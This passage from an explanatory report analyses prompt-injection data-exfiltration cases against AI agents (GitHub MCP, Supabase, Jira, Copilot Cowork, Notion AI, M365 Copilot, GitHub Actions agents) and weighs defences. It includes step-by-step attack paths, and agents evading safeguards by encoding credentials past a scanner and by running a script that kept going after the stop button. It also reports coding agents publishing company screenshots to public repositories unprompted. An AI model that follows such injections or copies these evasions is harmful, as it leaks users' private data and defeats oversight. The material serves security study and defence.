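6. The attacker, or anyone else, could read the pull request.

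The leaked information included the names of private repositories, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America. The agent had proposed adding all this to the README, the file that introduces a project to visitors. heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the README did not change, but the open pull request was enough to publish the data.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so the attack worked only if the user approved the calls or had already chosen "Always Allow". Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow", but gives no figure. An attentive user could have noticed that the agent was opening private repositories after a question about a Pacman game. But the connector can use the same tool to read public and private files, changing only the repository's name, so a standing permission for that tool may cover both.

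The demonstration shows that the path existed, but not how often an attack would succeed. Invariant Labs published no success rate, and Claude 4 Opus is now several generations old. The company also wrote that the weakness affected any agent using the connector, whatever the model. The path does exist for any such agent, but the success rate depends on the model. The path still existed in 2026. Levi reported in *GitLost* that a public issue had again led to a leak from a private repository that year, this time through an agent in an automated GitHub job.

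### Why blocking web requests would not have helped

Every tool call in the attack went to GitHub, the service the user had connected the agent to. An allowlist that contained only GitHub would have let all of them through, and an account check like the one Anthropic added after the Cowork leak would have too.

The agent copied data from a private repository to a public one on the same platform, so a network filter that checks only the destination's name could not detect the leak. To stop the pull request, a control would have to check which repository the agent was writing to, who could read it, and ideally where the text had come from.

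Agents have since leaked private data in the same way without any attacker. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that Glow Labs found the screenshots in more than 900 repositories, posted by developers at over 300 organisations. The developers had asked their agents to prove that a change to a user interface worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for pull requests only through the browser, and the agents worked from the command line, so some put the screenshots in public repositories instead. One large manufacturer's screenshots showed a utility company's billing records.

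Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and Opus 5, which resists prompt injection far better than the models of 2025. That resistance didn't help because nobody was deceiving the agent. It was trying to finish its task and chose a place where the wrong people could see the images. In 93% of the cases Glow Labs found, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, so a rule that let agents write only to company-owned repositories would have prevented most of these leaks. The rule would not stop Invariant's attack at a company that owns both the private repository and the public one.

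### One repository per session

Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. The rule blocks any tool call whose repository owner or name differs from those in earlier calls. In the demonstration, the agent would have read the Pacman issues and then been blocked at step 4, when it tried to open a private repository. It could still have followed the attacker's instructions, but it would have had no private GitHub data to publish.

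The rule also prevents an agent that starts in a private repository from then reading issues or opening a pull request in a public one.

Invariant Labs says the rule keeps "full functionality within authorized boundaries", but those boundaries exclude a lot of ordinary programming. Suppose a company publishes a library (code that other programs reuse) and uses it in a private application. Fixing a reported bug in the library changes how programs must call one of its functions. The agent should update both the library and the application and test that they still work together, but under the rule it can't look at the application to see how it uses the function.

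The developer can split the job into two sessions, fixing the library first and then giving a new session a description of the change. This order is fairly safe for private data because the second session can write only to the private repository, even if the description contains injected text. That text could still make the agent damage the code there. Starting with the application is riskier because the developer would carry notes from private code into a session that can publish them.

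Some of the connector's tools also need to be handled separately. Its code search takes a free-text query instead of a repository name, and can return results from several repositories. In August 2025 GitHub added tools for gists, snippets that users can share without a repository. If the user had turned those tools on, an agent confined to one private repository could publish that repository's contents in a gist without naming a second repository. The one-repository rule also doesn't protect private data from other sources. If the same session had access to the user's mailbox, the agent could copy an email into a pull request on its permitted repository.

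Enforcing the rule also requires keeping track of which repository the agent accessed first. MCP servers used to keep a record of their connection with each client, but the protocol dropped these records in July 2026, and GitHub removed them from its connector to make it faster. The rule now fits more naturally in the application running the agent, or in a proxy between the application and the connector. Even there, a rule that checks only connector calls would miss a public repository that the agent creates from the command line.

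Invariant Labs sold software for this purpose, which gave it a reason to argue that GitHub could not fix the problem alone. Its post recommends its Guardrails product for enforcing the rule and its MCP-scan product for monitoring, and invites readers to contact it about its security programme. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* agrees that the connector was working as designed, but says that tools like Invariant's were not a complete fix.

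A less restrictive rule would let an agent use several repositories and block it only from moving private text into a public one. GitHub's connector can now label results as public or private and as trusted or untrusted (pkg.go.dev, *ifc*, 2026), but separate software has to enforce the labels.

### Narrower access tokens

An access token is a credential that lets a program act for a user, within limits the user sets. If the token in the demonstration had covered only the Pacman repository, GitHub would have refused the requests at step 4. Restricting the token this way needs no extra software and no record of earlier calls. The limit still applies if the agent uses the same token outside the connector.

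A single-repository token requires the user to decide in advance which repository the agent will need. With Invariant's rule, a developer can work on one repository in the morning and another in the afternoon without changing anything, but with a single-repository token they have to replace or widen it. Invariant Labs called token permissions rigid for this reason. The developer with the library and the application would need a token that covered both, which would restore the path from private code to a public pull request.

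Many tokens probably give much wider access than that. The connector's documentation advises users to grant minimal permissions and keep separate tokens for separate projects. But most of the connector's tools require a permission called "repo", which on GitHub's older type of token covers every repository the user can access. Defra's *Official Technical Assessment*, written for UK government teams, warns that users habitually grant full repository access to make sure everything works.

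Users can limit GitHub's newer tokens to chosen repositories. Since January 2026, according to GitHub, the connector has hidden tools that an older token doesn't permit, but this doesn't reduce the number of repositories it can reach.

### Scanning for credentials

In August 2025, GitHub began scanning the connector's tool calls to public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access keys. If the scanner finds one, it blocks the call, but the user can choose to proceed. The protection is free and on by default. According to GitHub's documentation, it now also covers private repositories that have GitHub's Advanced Security product.

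This addresses a serious kind of leak, because an attacker with a working key can often get at much more data. It also rarely gets in users' way, since hardly anyone means to publish a key. But the scanner would have let through everything in Invariant's demonstration. A salary or a plan to move abroad can be written in ordinary prose, and nothing in the wording shows that it came from a private repository. GitHub acknowledged in its announcement that the feature won't stop leaks of data other than secrets.

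An injection might also get the agent to disguise a key before posting it, the trick that defeated Rahman and Kim's filter.

### What GitHub's connector offers now

GitHub has since added more controls, and the table shows how each would have affected the demonstration. The settings come from GitHub's December 2025 announcement and its June 2026 documentation for version 1.4.0 of the connector.

| Control | Default | Effect on the demonstrated attack | What the user loses |
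|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for hidden text | On | None, because the instructions were in plain view | Almost nothing |
| Secret scanning | On for public repositories | None, because no credentials leaked | Almost nothing |
| Lockdown mode | Off | Should withhold the attacker's issue at step 3 | Bug reports and comments from outsiders |
| Read-only mode | Off | Prevents the pull request at step 5 | All changes made through the connector |
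| Choice of individual tools | A standard set that includes writes | Prevents step 5 if the user leaves out every tool that can publish | Whatever the omitted tools did |

Neither of the two controls that are on by default would have stopped the attack. The controls that could have stopped it are optional, which is understandable because each one removes something people install the connector to do.

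Lockdown mode, which is unrelated to ChatGPT's setting of the same name, hides issues, pull requests and comments in public repositories unless their author has permission to change the code. DevClass called an early proposal for such a filter "interesting but crude" because it would discard many useful contributions. An agent that sorts incoming bug reports for a popular project would see very few of them. The mode doesn't filter private repositories, so it would miss a malicious report that an employee pasted into one.

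In August 2026 a developer tried the mode on someone else's repository. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports that the mode blocked an outsider's issue, as expected, but also blocked one whose author probably had permission. The connector had to look up each author's permissions, which the developer's token did not allow. The mode therefore seems to suit people working on their own projects better than people researching a bug in someone else's.

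The mode also had a flaw that made it check everyone's access with the first user's credentials on servers shared by several users, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026).

Of these controls, read-only mode comes closest to removing external communication. The agent can still read the stranger's issue and the private code, and if it has access to a local copy of the project, it can prepare a fix there. The developer then opens the pull request, which takes a minute or two per fix and gives them a chance to notice a salary in the proposed README. But the mode restricts only the connector, so a coding agent that also has a command shell and a GitHub credential could publish the same text through the shell.

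## A Supabase database agent that answered an attacker's support ticket

In mid-2025 the AI security company General Analysis showed how a coding assistant could leak a company's access keys by adding a row to the company's own database, because the support website displayed that row to the attacker. Unlike the pull request in Invariant Labs' demonstration, which appeared on a page that GitHub marks as public, a database row has no label showing that outsiders can read it.

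The company in this scenario stored its support tickets in Supabase, a database hosting service for application developers. Supabase's MCP server lets an agent query and change those databases. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that this one server, like GitHub's, provided all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

### How the keys reached the customer

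The database held the messages in each support ticket and, in a separate private table, access keys for other services. A developer had connected it to the coding application Cursor. The data took this path:

1. The attacker, posing as a customer, filed a ticket containing instructions for the developer's assistant.
2. The developer asked the assistant to list the latest support tickets.
3. The assistant queried the database, and the attacker's message entered its context window.
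4. The assistant followed the instructions and read every row in the table of keys.
5. It added a new message to the attacker's ticket, with the keys in it.
6. The attacker reloaded the ticket's page and read them.

Cursor normally asks its user to approve each tool call. As in the GitHub attack, a careful developer could therefore have stopped this one at step 4, when a request about tickets led to a query on a table of keys. Supabase now uses much the same attack as the example in its security documentation.

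### Why row-level security did not stop the leak

Row-level security is a feature of Postgres, the database software Supabase runs on. Ordinary permissions determine whether an account can use a table, and row-level security determines which rows it can read or change. Supabase's *Row Level Security* compares a policy to a condition that the database adds to every query. If a customer's account requests all support messages, the database returns only those in that customer's tickets.

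Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* and Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks* describe who could reach what in the demonstration:

| Who | Access to the database |
|---|---|
| Customer | Their own tickets and messages |
| Support staff | The tickets they handle, but not the table of keys |
| Developer's assistant | Every row of every table |

The assistant connected with "service_role", an account that Supabase designed to bypass row-level security and intends for a company's own server software. In its reply to the demonstration, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase objected that the connector does not bypass row-level security, but conceded that it had operated with higher privileges in this case. The objection is correct but doesn't help the victim, because the policies that the database enforced didn't cover the account the assistant was using.

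Row-level security worked as intended at step 6. The database checked that the ticket belonged to the attacker and returned all the ticket's messages, including the one with the keys.

An account with fewer permissions would have prevented this theft. Tansive, which makes software for restricting agents, replayed the attack with a support role that could read and write only the two ticket tables. The agent could still reply to customers but could not read the keys.

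That role could still read other customers' tickets, so an injection could make the agent copy one customer's messages into another's thread. Row-level security would not prevent this, because it checks the read and the write separately and the role is allowed to do both.

A stricter design would connect the agent as the customer whose ticket it is handling. It could then copy into the ticket only what that customer could already read. Supabase offers a separate connector for an application's own users. But an agent limited in this way couldn't consult internal notes or check whether other customers had reported the same fault. It also couldn't list everyone's latest tickets, which is what the developer asked for.

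### How a database row becomes a message

The write at step 5 was an ordinary database operation. The assistant would have used the same tool, "execute_sql", to add a line to an internal log that no customer sees. The tool runs any database command the model writes, and its description doesn't indicate which tables the support website displays. The website's code turned the new row into a message to an outsider, and the connector has no access to that code.

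Like the GitHub attack, this one would have gotten past a network filter, because the assistant had to contact Supabase to list the tickets. The attacker got the keys later through the company's own website, with a request that looked like any customer checking a ticket.

A developer can find some attacker-readable locations by checking the row-level security policies. If customers' accounts can read a table, anything the agent writes there may reach an attacker. But this check misses tables that customers can't query directly but whose contents can still reach them through the company's server. For example, the server might use its own privileged account to copy a delivery note into an email. The developer would therefore also have to trace where the server sends each table's contents.

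OpenAI's advice for Lockdown Mode is to allow a write only after confirming that an attacker can't see its effect. That advice is therefore hard to apply to a general database tool, because permission to use the tool covers every table the account can write to, including any that someone later adds to the website. Meta's Rule of Two avoids the problem by counting every write, whether or not an attacker can see its effect.

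### What read-only mode removes

Supabase's connector has a read-only mode. According to Supabase, it runs queries as a database user without write permission and disables the connector's other tools for making changes. With this mode on in the demonstration, the assistant could still have followed the attacker's instructions, but the database would have rejected the new message at step 5. The developer could still have listed the tickets, since that only requires reading them.

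The protection depends on how a connector enforces read-only mode. Datadog Security Labs found a flaw in a different Postgres connector, a reference version by Anthropic, that let an agent run arbitrary database commands even though the connector was meant to be read-only.

Even if read-only mode works perfectly, steps 1 to 4 still happen and the keys enter the context window. Supabase calls prompt injection the main concern even in this mode. The assistant could send the keys out through another tool in the session, such as a command shell, a web browser or a second connector.

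*When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* (Willison, August 2025) reports that Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack that leaked data by a different route. The attacker sent a support email to Zendesk, a customer-service product, which passed it on to the ticketing system Jira as a new ticket. The coding agent Cursor read the ticket, searched the developer's code for a secret and sent it out in a web request. Making the ticket connector read-only would not have stopped the leak, because the agent didn't need to write anything in the ticket.

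Read-only mode is much more limiting when the developer is building an application, because the agent can no longer change a table's structure, create a test copy of the database or deploy a function (a small program that runs on Supabase's servers). These tasks are some of the main reasons to install the connector.

A developer could keep them by using one session with write access to a development database of invented data, and another with read-only access to the live one. The sessions have to stay separate, because an injection in a real ticket could make an agent with both connections copy the keys into the development database or into a function that anyone can call over the web.

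### Supabase's reply and the current settings

Supabase said in a reply published on 16 September 2025 that no customer had reported a data leak through the connector. This is weak evidence that none had occurred, since a company might not connect stolen keys with an old support ticket. But the attack does leave a conspicuous trace, because the keys stay in the support thread unless someone deletes them.

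Supabase had already tried to make the model resist instructions found in the data. It wrapped query results in warnings not to follow them, and tested the warnings on less capable models, which are easier to deceive. It also experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and that developers should never connect agents directly to production data, the live data of real customers.

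This advice removes the private data but not the agent's ability to communicate. It suits a developer designing a ticket system with made-up tickets, but not one who wants to know what customers complained about this morning. Supabase also acknowledged that many people who build applications with AI have no separate development database, but it repeated the advice when it launched a hosted version of the connector.

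The guidance has since become less strict. *Supabase MCP Server*, a later version of the documentation for Snap's own cloud service, permits connecting to production when the task requires it. The developer should then use read-only mode, limit the connector to one project and a few groups of tools, and request as little data as possible. An unattended monitoring agent should report a recommendation instead of making a change.

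Developers still have to select read-only mode themselves. Supabase recommends turning it on by default, but the basic connection address in its setup instructions leaves it out. That address also omits the setting that limits the agent to one project, so the agent can reach every project in the account. Supabase says its dashboard fills in these settings, so a developer's protection may depend on where they copied the address from. The sample address in Snap's version has neither setting and turns on the tools for running database commands and deploying functions.

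The newer documentation also describes a confirmation prompt for destructive database commands, such as deletions. The prompt probably wouldn't appear in General Analysis' attack, because adding a message to a ticket isn't destructive.

### A similar leak through Jira

The network security company Cato Networks had published a closely related attack on 19 June 2025. In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) demonstrated it on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's product for handling requests from customers and staff. An outsider submitted a ticket containing instructions, and a support engineer processed it with a Claude model connected to Atlassian's MCP server. The model followed the instructions, collected internal data and wrote it into the ticket. Waizel and colleagues gave no success rate.

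They also found many companies' support portals with a simple Google search. An attacker could easily find places to submit a ticket, though the search doesn't show which companies use agents.

The agent in this attack acted with the engineer's own permissions and didn't need an account that bypassed the usual restrictions. A support engineer may need both to read internal records and to reply to customers, so narrowing the account's permissions would be harder than in the Supabase case, where the assistant had access to keys that had nothing to do with support.

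Blocking writes is easier, because a filter can recognise tool calls that create, add or edit something. Waizel and colleagues suggest a rule that blocks these calls or raises an alert, and Cato's product can enforce this rule. With the calls blocked, the agent could still summarise tickets but not reply automatically. It might also be unable to sort them, if it records a ticket's category by editing the ticket. Atlassian advises customers to consider requiring human approval before any action that changes data or state.

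A rule that covered only replies to customers would not stop attacks that spread through internal messages. In a hypothetical example from Waizel and colleagues, an attacker takes over a business partner's email account and submits a request through the partner's portal. When an employee uses the agent to answer it, the agent adds a comment with a malicious link to every open Jira issue. The comments go only to colleagues, one of whom clicks the link and downloads malware.

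### What a support agent loses if it can only draft

Suppose a company lets its support agent read tickets and customer records but has a person send every reply. The agent can still summarise a long complaint, look up the customer's account and propose an answer. But a customer who writes at three in the morning has to wait until someone is at work, even if the answer is a link to a help page.

The staff time needed depends on how long each check takes. If the company gets 400 tickets a day and a reply takes six minutes to write, answering them by hand takes 40 hours. Checking each draft for one minute would take just under seven. The company would still save most of the time, but checking would take up nearly one person's full working day, which automatic replies would avoid.

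One minute may also be too short to check a draft reliably. A list of access keys in a reply about a broken app is easy to spot, but a single detail from another customer's account could look normal. A reviewer who approves hundreds of drafts a day may become as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts.

The software has to enforce the difference between a draft and a sent message. If both are rows in the same table, and a column controls which ones the customer can see, an agent with general write access could change that column and send its own draft. The agent instead needs a tool that can only create drafts, so that it can't send a message without the person's approval.

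The company could let the agent answer simple tickets by choosing from a fixed list of replies. An injection could still make the agent leak data through its choice of replies, as in the Hugging Face example, but only slowly. With 32 possible replies, each choice conveys at most five bits, so leaking the 120-bit key from that example would take at least 24 replies. The replies also couldn't include details such as a delivery date unless ordinary code inserted them from the customer's own record. A person would still have to answer any question the company hadn't anticipated.

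## Copilot Cowork and Notion AI: leaks through the user's own inbox and documents

*Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a May 2026 report by PromptArmor, describes how an attacker could steal files by getting an agent to send its own user a message. Such a message looks much safer than what the agent wrote in the Supabase and Jira attacks, because outsiders can't open the user's inbox. In those attacks, the agent wrote to the attacker's own ticket, so the attacker could read it.

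Copilot Cowork is Microsoft's agent for office work. It can send email through Outlook, post messages in Teams, change calendars, and edit files stored in OneDrive and SharePoint. It is a separate product from Anthropic's Claude Cowork, although it mostly uses Claude models. It acts with its user's permissions, and its code runs in a sandbox that is supposed to block network access.

### An exception for messages to oneself

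According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*, a notice to administrators about the preview version, Cowork needs the user's explicit approval before it sends an email or a Teams message. PromptArmor found that Cowork sent messages without approval when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this.

The exception is easy to understand. Someone who asks for a weekly summary by email doesn't want to approve its delivery. But the exception allowed this attack:

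1. The user had files with financial and personal data in OneDrive or SharePoint.
2. The user uploaded a skill, the same kind of instruction file as in the attack on Claude Cowork. Five of its 81 lines were an injection.
3. The user asked Cowork to review the week's work, and Cowork loaded the skill.
4. Cowork followed the injection and fetched a download link for each recent file. These links work without a login, so anyone who has one can download the file.
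5. Cowork wrote the links into the addresses of images on the attacker's website and sent the user a Teams message containing those images.
6. The user opened the message. Teams requested the images, which delivered the links to the attacker's server.
7. The attacker could then download the files.

Cowork never prompted the user for approval, and its activity log did not show what the message contained. The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. That is a small sample, but five successes in a row would have less than about a 5% chance if the true success rate were below 55%.

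Cowork normally chose between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When PromptArmor selected Opus 4.7, the more capable of the two, the same injection leaked more files because the model searched for them more thoroughly. Anthropic's newer models resist injections better, so the injection may succeed less often now.

### The agent's write and the reader's request

The leak happened in steps 5 and 6, which could be hours apart. At step 5 the agent moved data from one Microsoft service to another, and no outsider received anything. At step 6, after the agent had finished, Teams contacted the attacker's server. A firewall around the agent's sandbox would have had nothing to block at step 5 and would not have covered Teams at step 6.

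A list of trusted recipients, one of the restrictions in Meta's Email-Bot example, wouldn't have helped either, because the user is the most trusted recipient. OpenAI's ranking of writes by visibility would rate this message correctly only if the administrator also considers what the reader's software does with it. Under Meta's Rule of Two, Cowork would have needed supervision to send the message.

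The download links made the theft much larger than an image request would normally allow. A web address can hold only a limited amount of text, but that is enough for a link that gives access to a file of any size, whether or not the agent has read it.

Administrators can stop Cowork from getting these links by blocking downloads, either for a whole SharePoint site or for files with a certain sensitivity label. This makes office work much harder. According to the Microsoft documentation that PromptArmor quotes, people can then open the files only in a browser, and can't print them, download them or open them in apps such as Word and Excel. Even with downloads blocked, Cowork can still read the files, so an injection could put short extracts into an image's address.

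A simpler fix would be for Microsoft to remove outside images from everything the agent writes. The agent could still attach a chart as a file. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) warns that chat programs may also send requests by fetching a linked page to show a preview, so Microsoft would have to turn off those previews too. Data could still leak if the user clicked a link.

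Microsoft could also require approval for messages Cowork sends to its own user, but this would interfere with scheduled tasks, which run repeatedly with nobody present. The summary from a weekly review, for example, would wait until the user came back. PromptArmor points out that a weekly review is the kind of task people would schedule, and an injection in its skill could steal new files every week.

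PromptArmor considered the problem a risk of Cowork's design rather than a specific bug, and published its report to warn users. The report includes no fix or reply from Microsoft. On 26 May, Willison (2026) called preventing this kind of theft the biggest continuing challenge in designing agent systems.

Microsoft did fix a more conventional flaw in Cowork. A service outside the sandbox copied files in and out, and would fetch a file from any web address. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes how a malicious script in a skill could use this service to send emails and documents to the attacker and collect new commands. The script kept running in the background even after the user pressed the stop button. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had fixed it.

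### Notion AI saved the edit before asking

Notion is an application in which teams keep shared documents and databases. Its assistant, Notion AI, had a safeguard that Cowork's self-addressed messages lacked, since it asked the user before trusting an unfamiliar website. But the question came too late. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* gives the order of events in a demonstration with a job applicant's CV:

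1. The user uploaded the CV, which contained an injection in tiny white text, and asked Notion AI to update a hiring tracker.
2. Notion AI collected the tracker's text and wrote it into the address of an image on the attacker's server.
3. Notion AI inserted the image into the tracker, and Notion saved the edit.
4. The user's browser requested the image, and the attacker's server logged the request.
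5. Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside site.
6. The user answered, but refusing made no difference.

The attacker's log contained salary expectations, feedback on candidates and the company's diversity hiring goals.

Unlike the approvals in Anthropic's study, this one would have failed even if the user had been careful. For the approval to work, Notion would have to keep the edit out of the live page until the user accepted it. The preview would also have to show the image's address as text, because displaying the image would send a request to that address.

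Notion had tightened its rules a few months earlier, after a September 2025 demonstration in which a malicious PDF got its agents to leak data. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after data leak* (2025) reports that Notion began requiring approval before an agent opened a suspicious link, and let administrators turn off agents' web access. But the approval rule does not cover PromptArmor's demonstration, because the user's browser made the request, not the agent.

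PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that receives and sorts security reports for software makers. HackerOne's staff closed the report five days later as not applicable, apparently before Notion had seen it. PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026. Notion contacted PromptArmor the same day and deployed a fix that night.

The fix covered edits to documents. PromptArmor also found that Notion Mail's drafting assistant could display external images in a draft email, and it mentions no fix for that. The risk there is smaller, because the assistant seems to read only the Notion pages that the user names.

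### Four ways an internal write can reach an attacker

Text in a private place can leak in several ways, including when it is displayed. The examples in the table are demonstrations by researchers, not known thefts from real customers.

| How the text gets out | Documented example | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider already has access | An intruder reads an agent's output in the user's OneDrive | An agent posts meeting notes in a Teams channel, and one member is a guest from a supplier |
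| Someone changes the sharing settings later | None known | An agent adds salary figures to a project plan, and a manager later shares the plan with a contractor |
| A program that displays the text makes a request | Teams and Notion load images with stolen data in their addresses | A calendar application fetches a preview of a link in a private event |
| An automation or a second agent passes it on | Microsoft's file processing contacts an address in a saved document | A second agent emails a folder's contents to clients every Friday |

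### An intruder who could read OneDrive but not Gmail

*When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) summarises a conference demonstration by the security company Altered Security. The victim was a fictional finance chief who used Copilot Cowork to summarise newsletters from a private Gmail account. The attacker used a phishing message to get into the victim's OneDrive, but this did not give access to the Gmail account.

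Cowork stores its skills in the user's OneDrive, so the attacker could replace the newsletter skill with a poisoned version. The next time the user ran it, Cowork produced the usual summary and also saved a file of personal details from the mailbox to OneDrive. The attacker opened the file and found a home address, a credit card number and a shared Netflix password. Cowork did not refuse to save the file, because it was writing only to the user's own storage.

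An attacker who can read someone's OneDrive has already done serious harm without any agent. Cowork also gave the attacker access to a mailbox they could not otherwise open. The speaker also said that the poisoned skill took a lot of trial and error to build and that the attack had worked for about two months. Microsoft is adding more data protection to Cowork.

### Documents that outsiders can read later

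The second way data can leak, which requires no break-in, is through a user sharing a document the agent has edited. Suppose an injection in a supplier's document makes an agent copy salary figures into the last page of a project plan in March. Only four colleagues can open the plan, so an administrator who checks who has access finds nothing wrong. In June a manager shares the plan with the supplier, who reads the salary figures on the last page.

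To prevent this with a check in March, the company would have had to predict what the manager would do. Instead, it would have to check the document again when someone shared it, or keep private data out of any document that people might share. The attacker can't control the timing, so this method is less reliable than an image request. But a supplier who asks to see the plan for a project they are working on will often get it.

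An agent can also change who can read a document just by moving it. PromptArmor warns that Cowork can reorganise folders, which may put a sensitive file where more people can open it. A prompt injection could cause this, but it could also happen by accident when the agent tidies up.

Even the current readers may be hard to identify. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Cowork belongs to, shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that security experts are concerned about how much that is. PromptArmor's list of causes includes old Teams memberships, SharePoint sites open to the whole organisation and OneDrive links that work for anyone. A company therefore has to review those permissions before relying on "only colleagues can see this", and keep reviewing them.

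### Files that leaked after the chat had ended

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three ways to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works with Cato AI Labs, part of the company behind the Jira demonstration. Each attack began with an email that the victim never had to open. Copilot found the email while answering an ordinary work question and followed its instructions.

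In one attack, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link whose address included confidential data. Microsoft's servers then processed the file in the background and sent the data out. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file.

By then the user had no running agent to stop and no message to avoid opening. Copilot's only unusual action during the session was to create a document, which many users ask it to do. Turning off file creation would have prevented the leak, but it would also have removed one of the main reasons to have an office assistant. Microsoft could instead stop its background processing from contacting outside addresses, which users would probably notice much less.

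Another attack used an image. The browser asked Bing, Microsoft's search service, for the image, and Bing fetched it from the attacker's server. A rule that lets a page load images only from trusted services fails if one of those services will fetch an image from anywhere. In January, PromptArmor had warned Notion about a similar weakness.

The remaining attack broke out of the sandbox in which Copilot runs code. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) dates Microsoft's fixes to 17 September for the sandbox, 11 November for the saved files and 15 November for Bing. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Cato knew of no affected customers.

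### Instructions that pass from one document to the next

Like an automation, a second agent can pass on text, but it may also follow instructions in that text. In July 2026, *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) described hidden instructions in a Word document that made Copilot change the figures in a report. Copilot also copied the instructions into the finished report, where they could affect the next document someone made from it. Microsoft had issued two fixes by then, but neither removed the underlying flaw.

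That attack corrupted reports but did not send data to anyone. A version that steals data is hypothetical, but it would need only one more agent. Suppose a company has an offline agent that compares confidential bids from suppliers. One supplier's bid contains injected instructions, and the agent copies them into its summary along with the rivals' prices. Later, an agent with web access reads the summary to prepare a market report, follows the instructions and sends the prices to that supplier.

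A document written by a colleague's agent can still be untrustworthy. The company may overlook this and think the online agent is safe because it reads only documents from the company's own folders. The offline agent also seems safe under Willison's trifecta, because it can't communicate externally.

The company could require the online agent to treat every document written by an agent that had read outside text as untrusted. Under the trifecta, the online agent would then have to give up either private data or web access whenever it opened one of those documents. This would happen more often as agents wrote more of the company's documents.

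## GitHub Agentic Workflows: a leak despite a firewall and staged writes

The attacks on Copilot and Notion AI began when a user gave the agent a task, but on GitHub a stranger can sometimes start the agent. GitHub Actions runs jobs automatically in response to events in a repository, such as when someone opens an issue or pull request. Some projects use an AI agent in these jobs to review code or sort bug reports. Usually nobody is present to approve the agent's tool calls, and the job may have access to passwords and keys.

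GitHub designed its Agentic Workflows for this situation. The agent works behind a network firewall and can propose changes but not make them. In July 2026, Noma Security published a demonstration in which the agent still leaked private text through a comment it had permission to propose.

### Credentials returned through GitHub

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes earlier attacks on three agents that work on GitHub. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, found the first and then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on the others. "Comment and Control" is a pun on "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct malware and collect what it steals. That channel normally needs a server, but in these attacks GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen credentials.

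| Agent | Where the attacker put the instructions | How the credentials came back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | A comment on the pull request, presented as a security finding |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | The title of an issue and comments on it | A public comment on the issue |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | A part of an issue that GitHub does not display | A file in a commit, inside a new pull request |

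The Anthropic agent could run shell commands, and the job had passed it the project's credentials as environment variables, which are settings a program passes to the programs it starts. The agent's output also went into the job's log, where an attacker could read the credentials without leaving a trace in the pull request's conversation.

GitHub's agent had three extra protections. One hid credentials from the commands the agent ran, another scanned commits for credentials, and a firewall limited network connections. All three failed:

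- Other programs on the same machine still had the credentials, and the agent could read them from there.
- The agent encoded the credentials, so the scanner did not recognise them.
- The firewall allowed connections to GitHub, because the agent's job was to send commits there.

The resulting file contained four credentials. This attack required the victim to assign the issue to Copilot after seeing only its harmless visible part, while the other two attacks could start automatically. Not every project was exposed, because GitHub Actions by default withholds secrets from jobs started by pull requests from outsiders' copies of a repository, though some projects override that default.

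All three companies confirmed the findings and paid small rewards. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, but said it had not designed the tool to withstand prompt injection. It blocked the one command that the demonstration used to read the credentials. Guan objects that other commands can read them too, and recommends allowing only the few tools a reviewer needs. Google added warnings to its agent's standing instructions, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan showed from the product's code that the product was supposed to prevent the leak, GitHub reopened the report and called the problem an architectural limitation.

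Anthropic's and Google's fixes both left the agent with access to the credentials. Blocking outside servers would not have stopped the attacks, because none of them used one.

### From a stranger's issue to a posted comment

GitHub had already described a design that does remove the credentials. Its *Under the hood* (March 2026) explains the security of Agentic Workflows, a separate product from Copilot Agent. GitHub assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will abuse any channel it legitimately has.

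Suppose a project wants an agent to reply to new issues. Together with GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the March post describes roughly this sequence:

1. The project's maintainers write the agent's instructions in ordinary English and list what it may do. A compiler turns this into a GitHub Actions job. In strict mode, the default, it rejects a configuration that gives the agent write permission.
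2. Someone files an issue. Ordinary code cleans the text, for example by removing links to sites that are not on the project's list. Instructions in plain English survive the cleaning.
3. The agent starts in a container, an isolated environment, with read-only access to GitHub. It holds no credentials. A proxy adds the key for the language model, and a gateway keeps the keys for MCP servers.
4. A firewall sends the agent's web traffic through another proxy, which permits only listed domains.
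5. The agent requests a comment. A part of the system called safe outputs records the request in a file without contacting GitHub.
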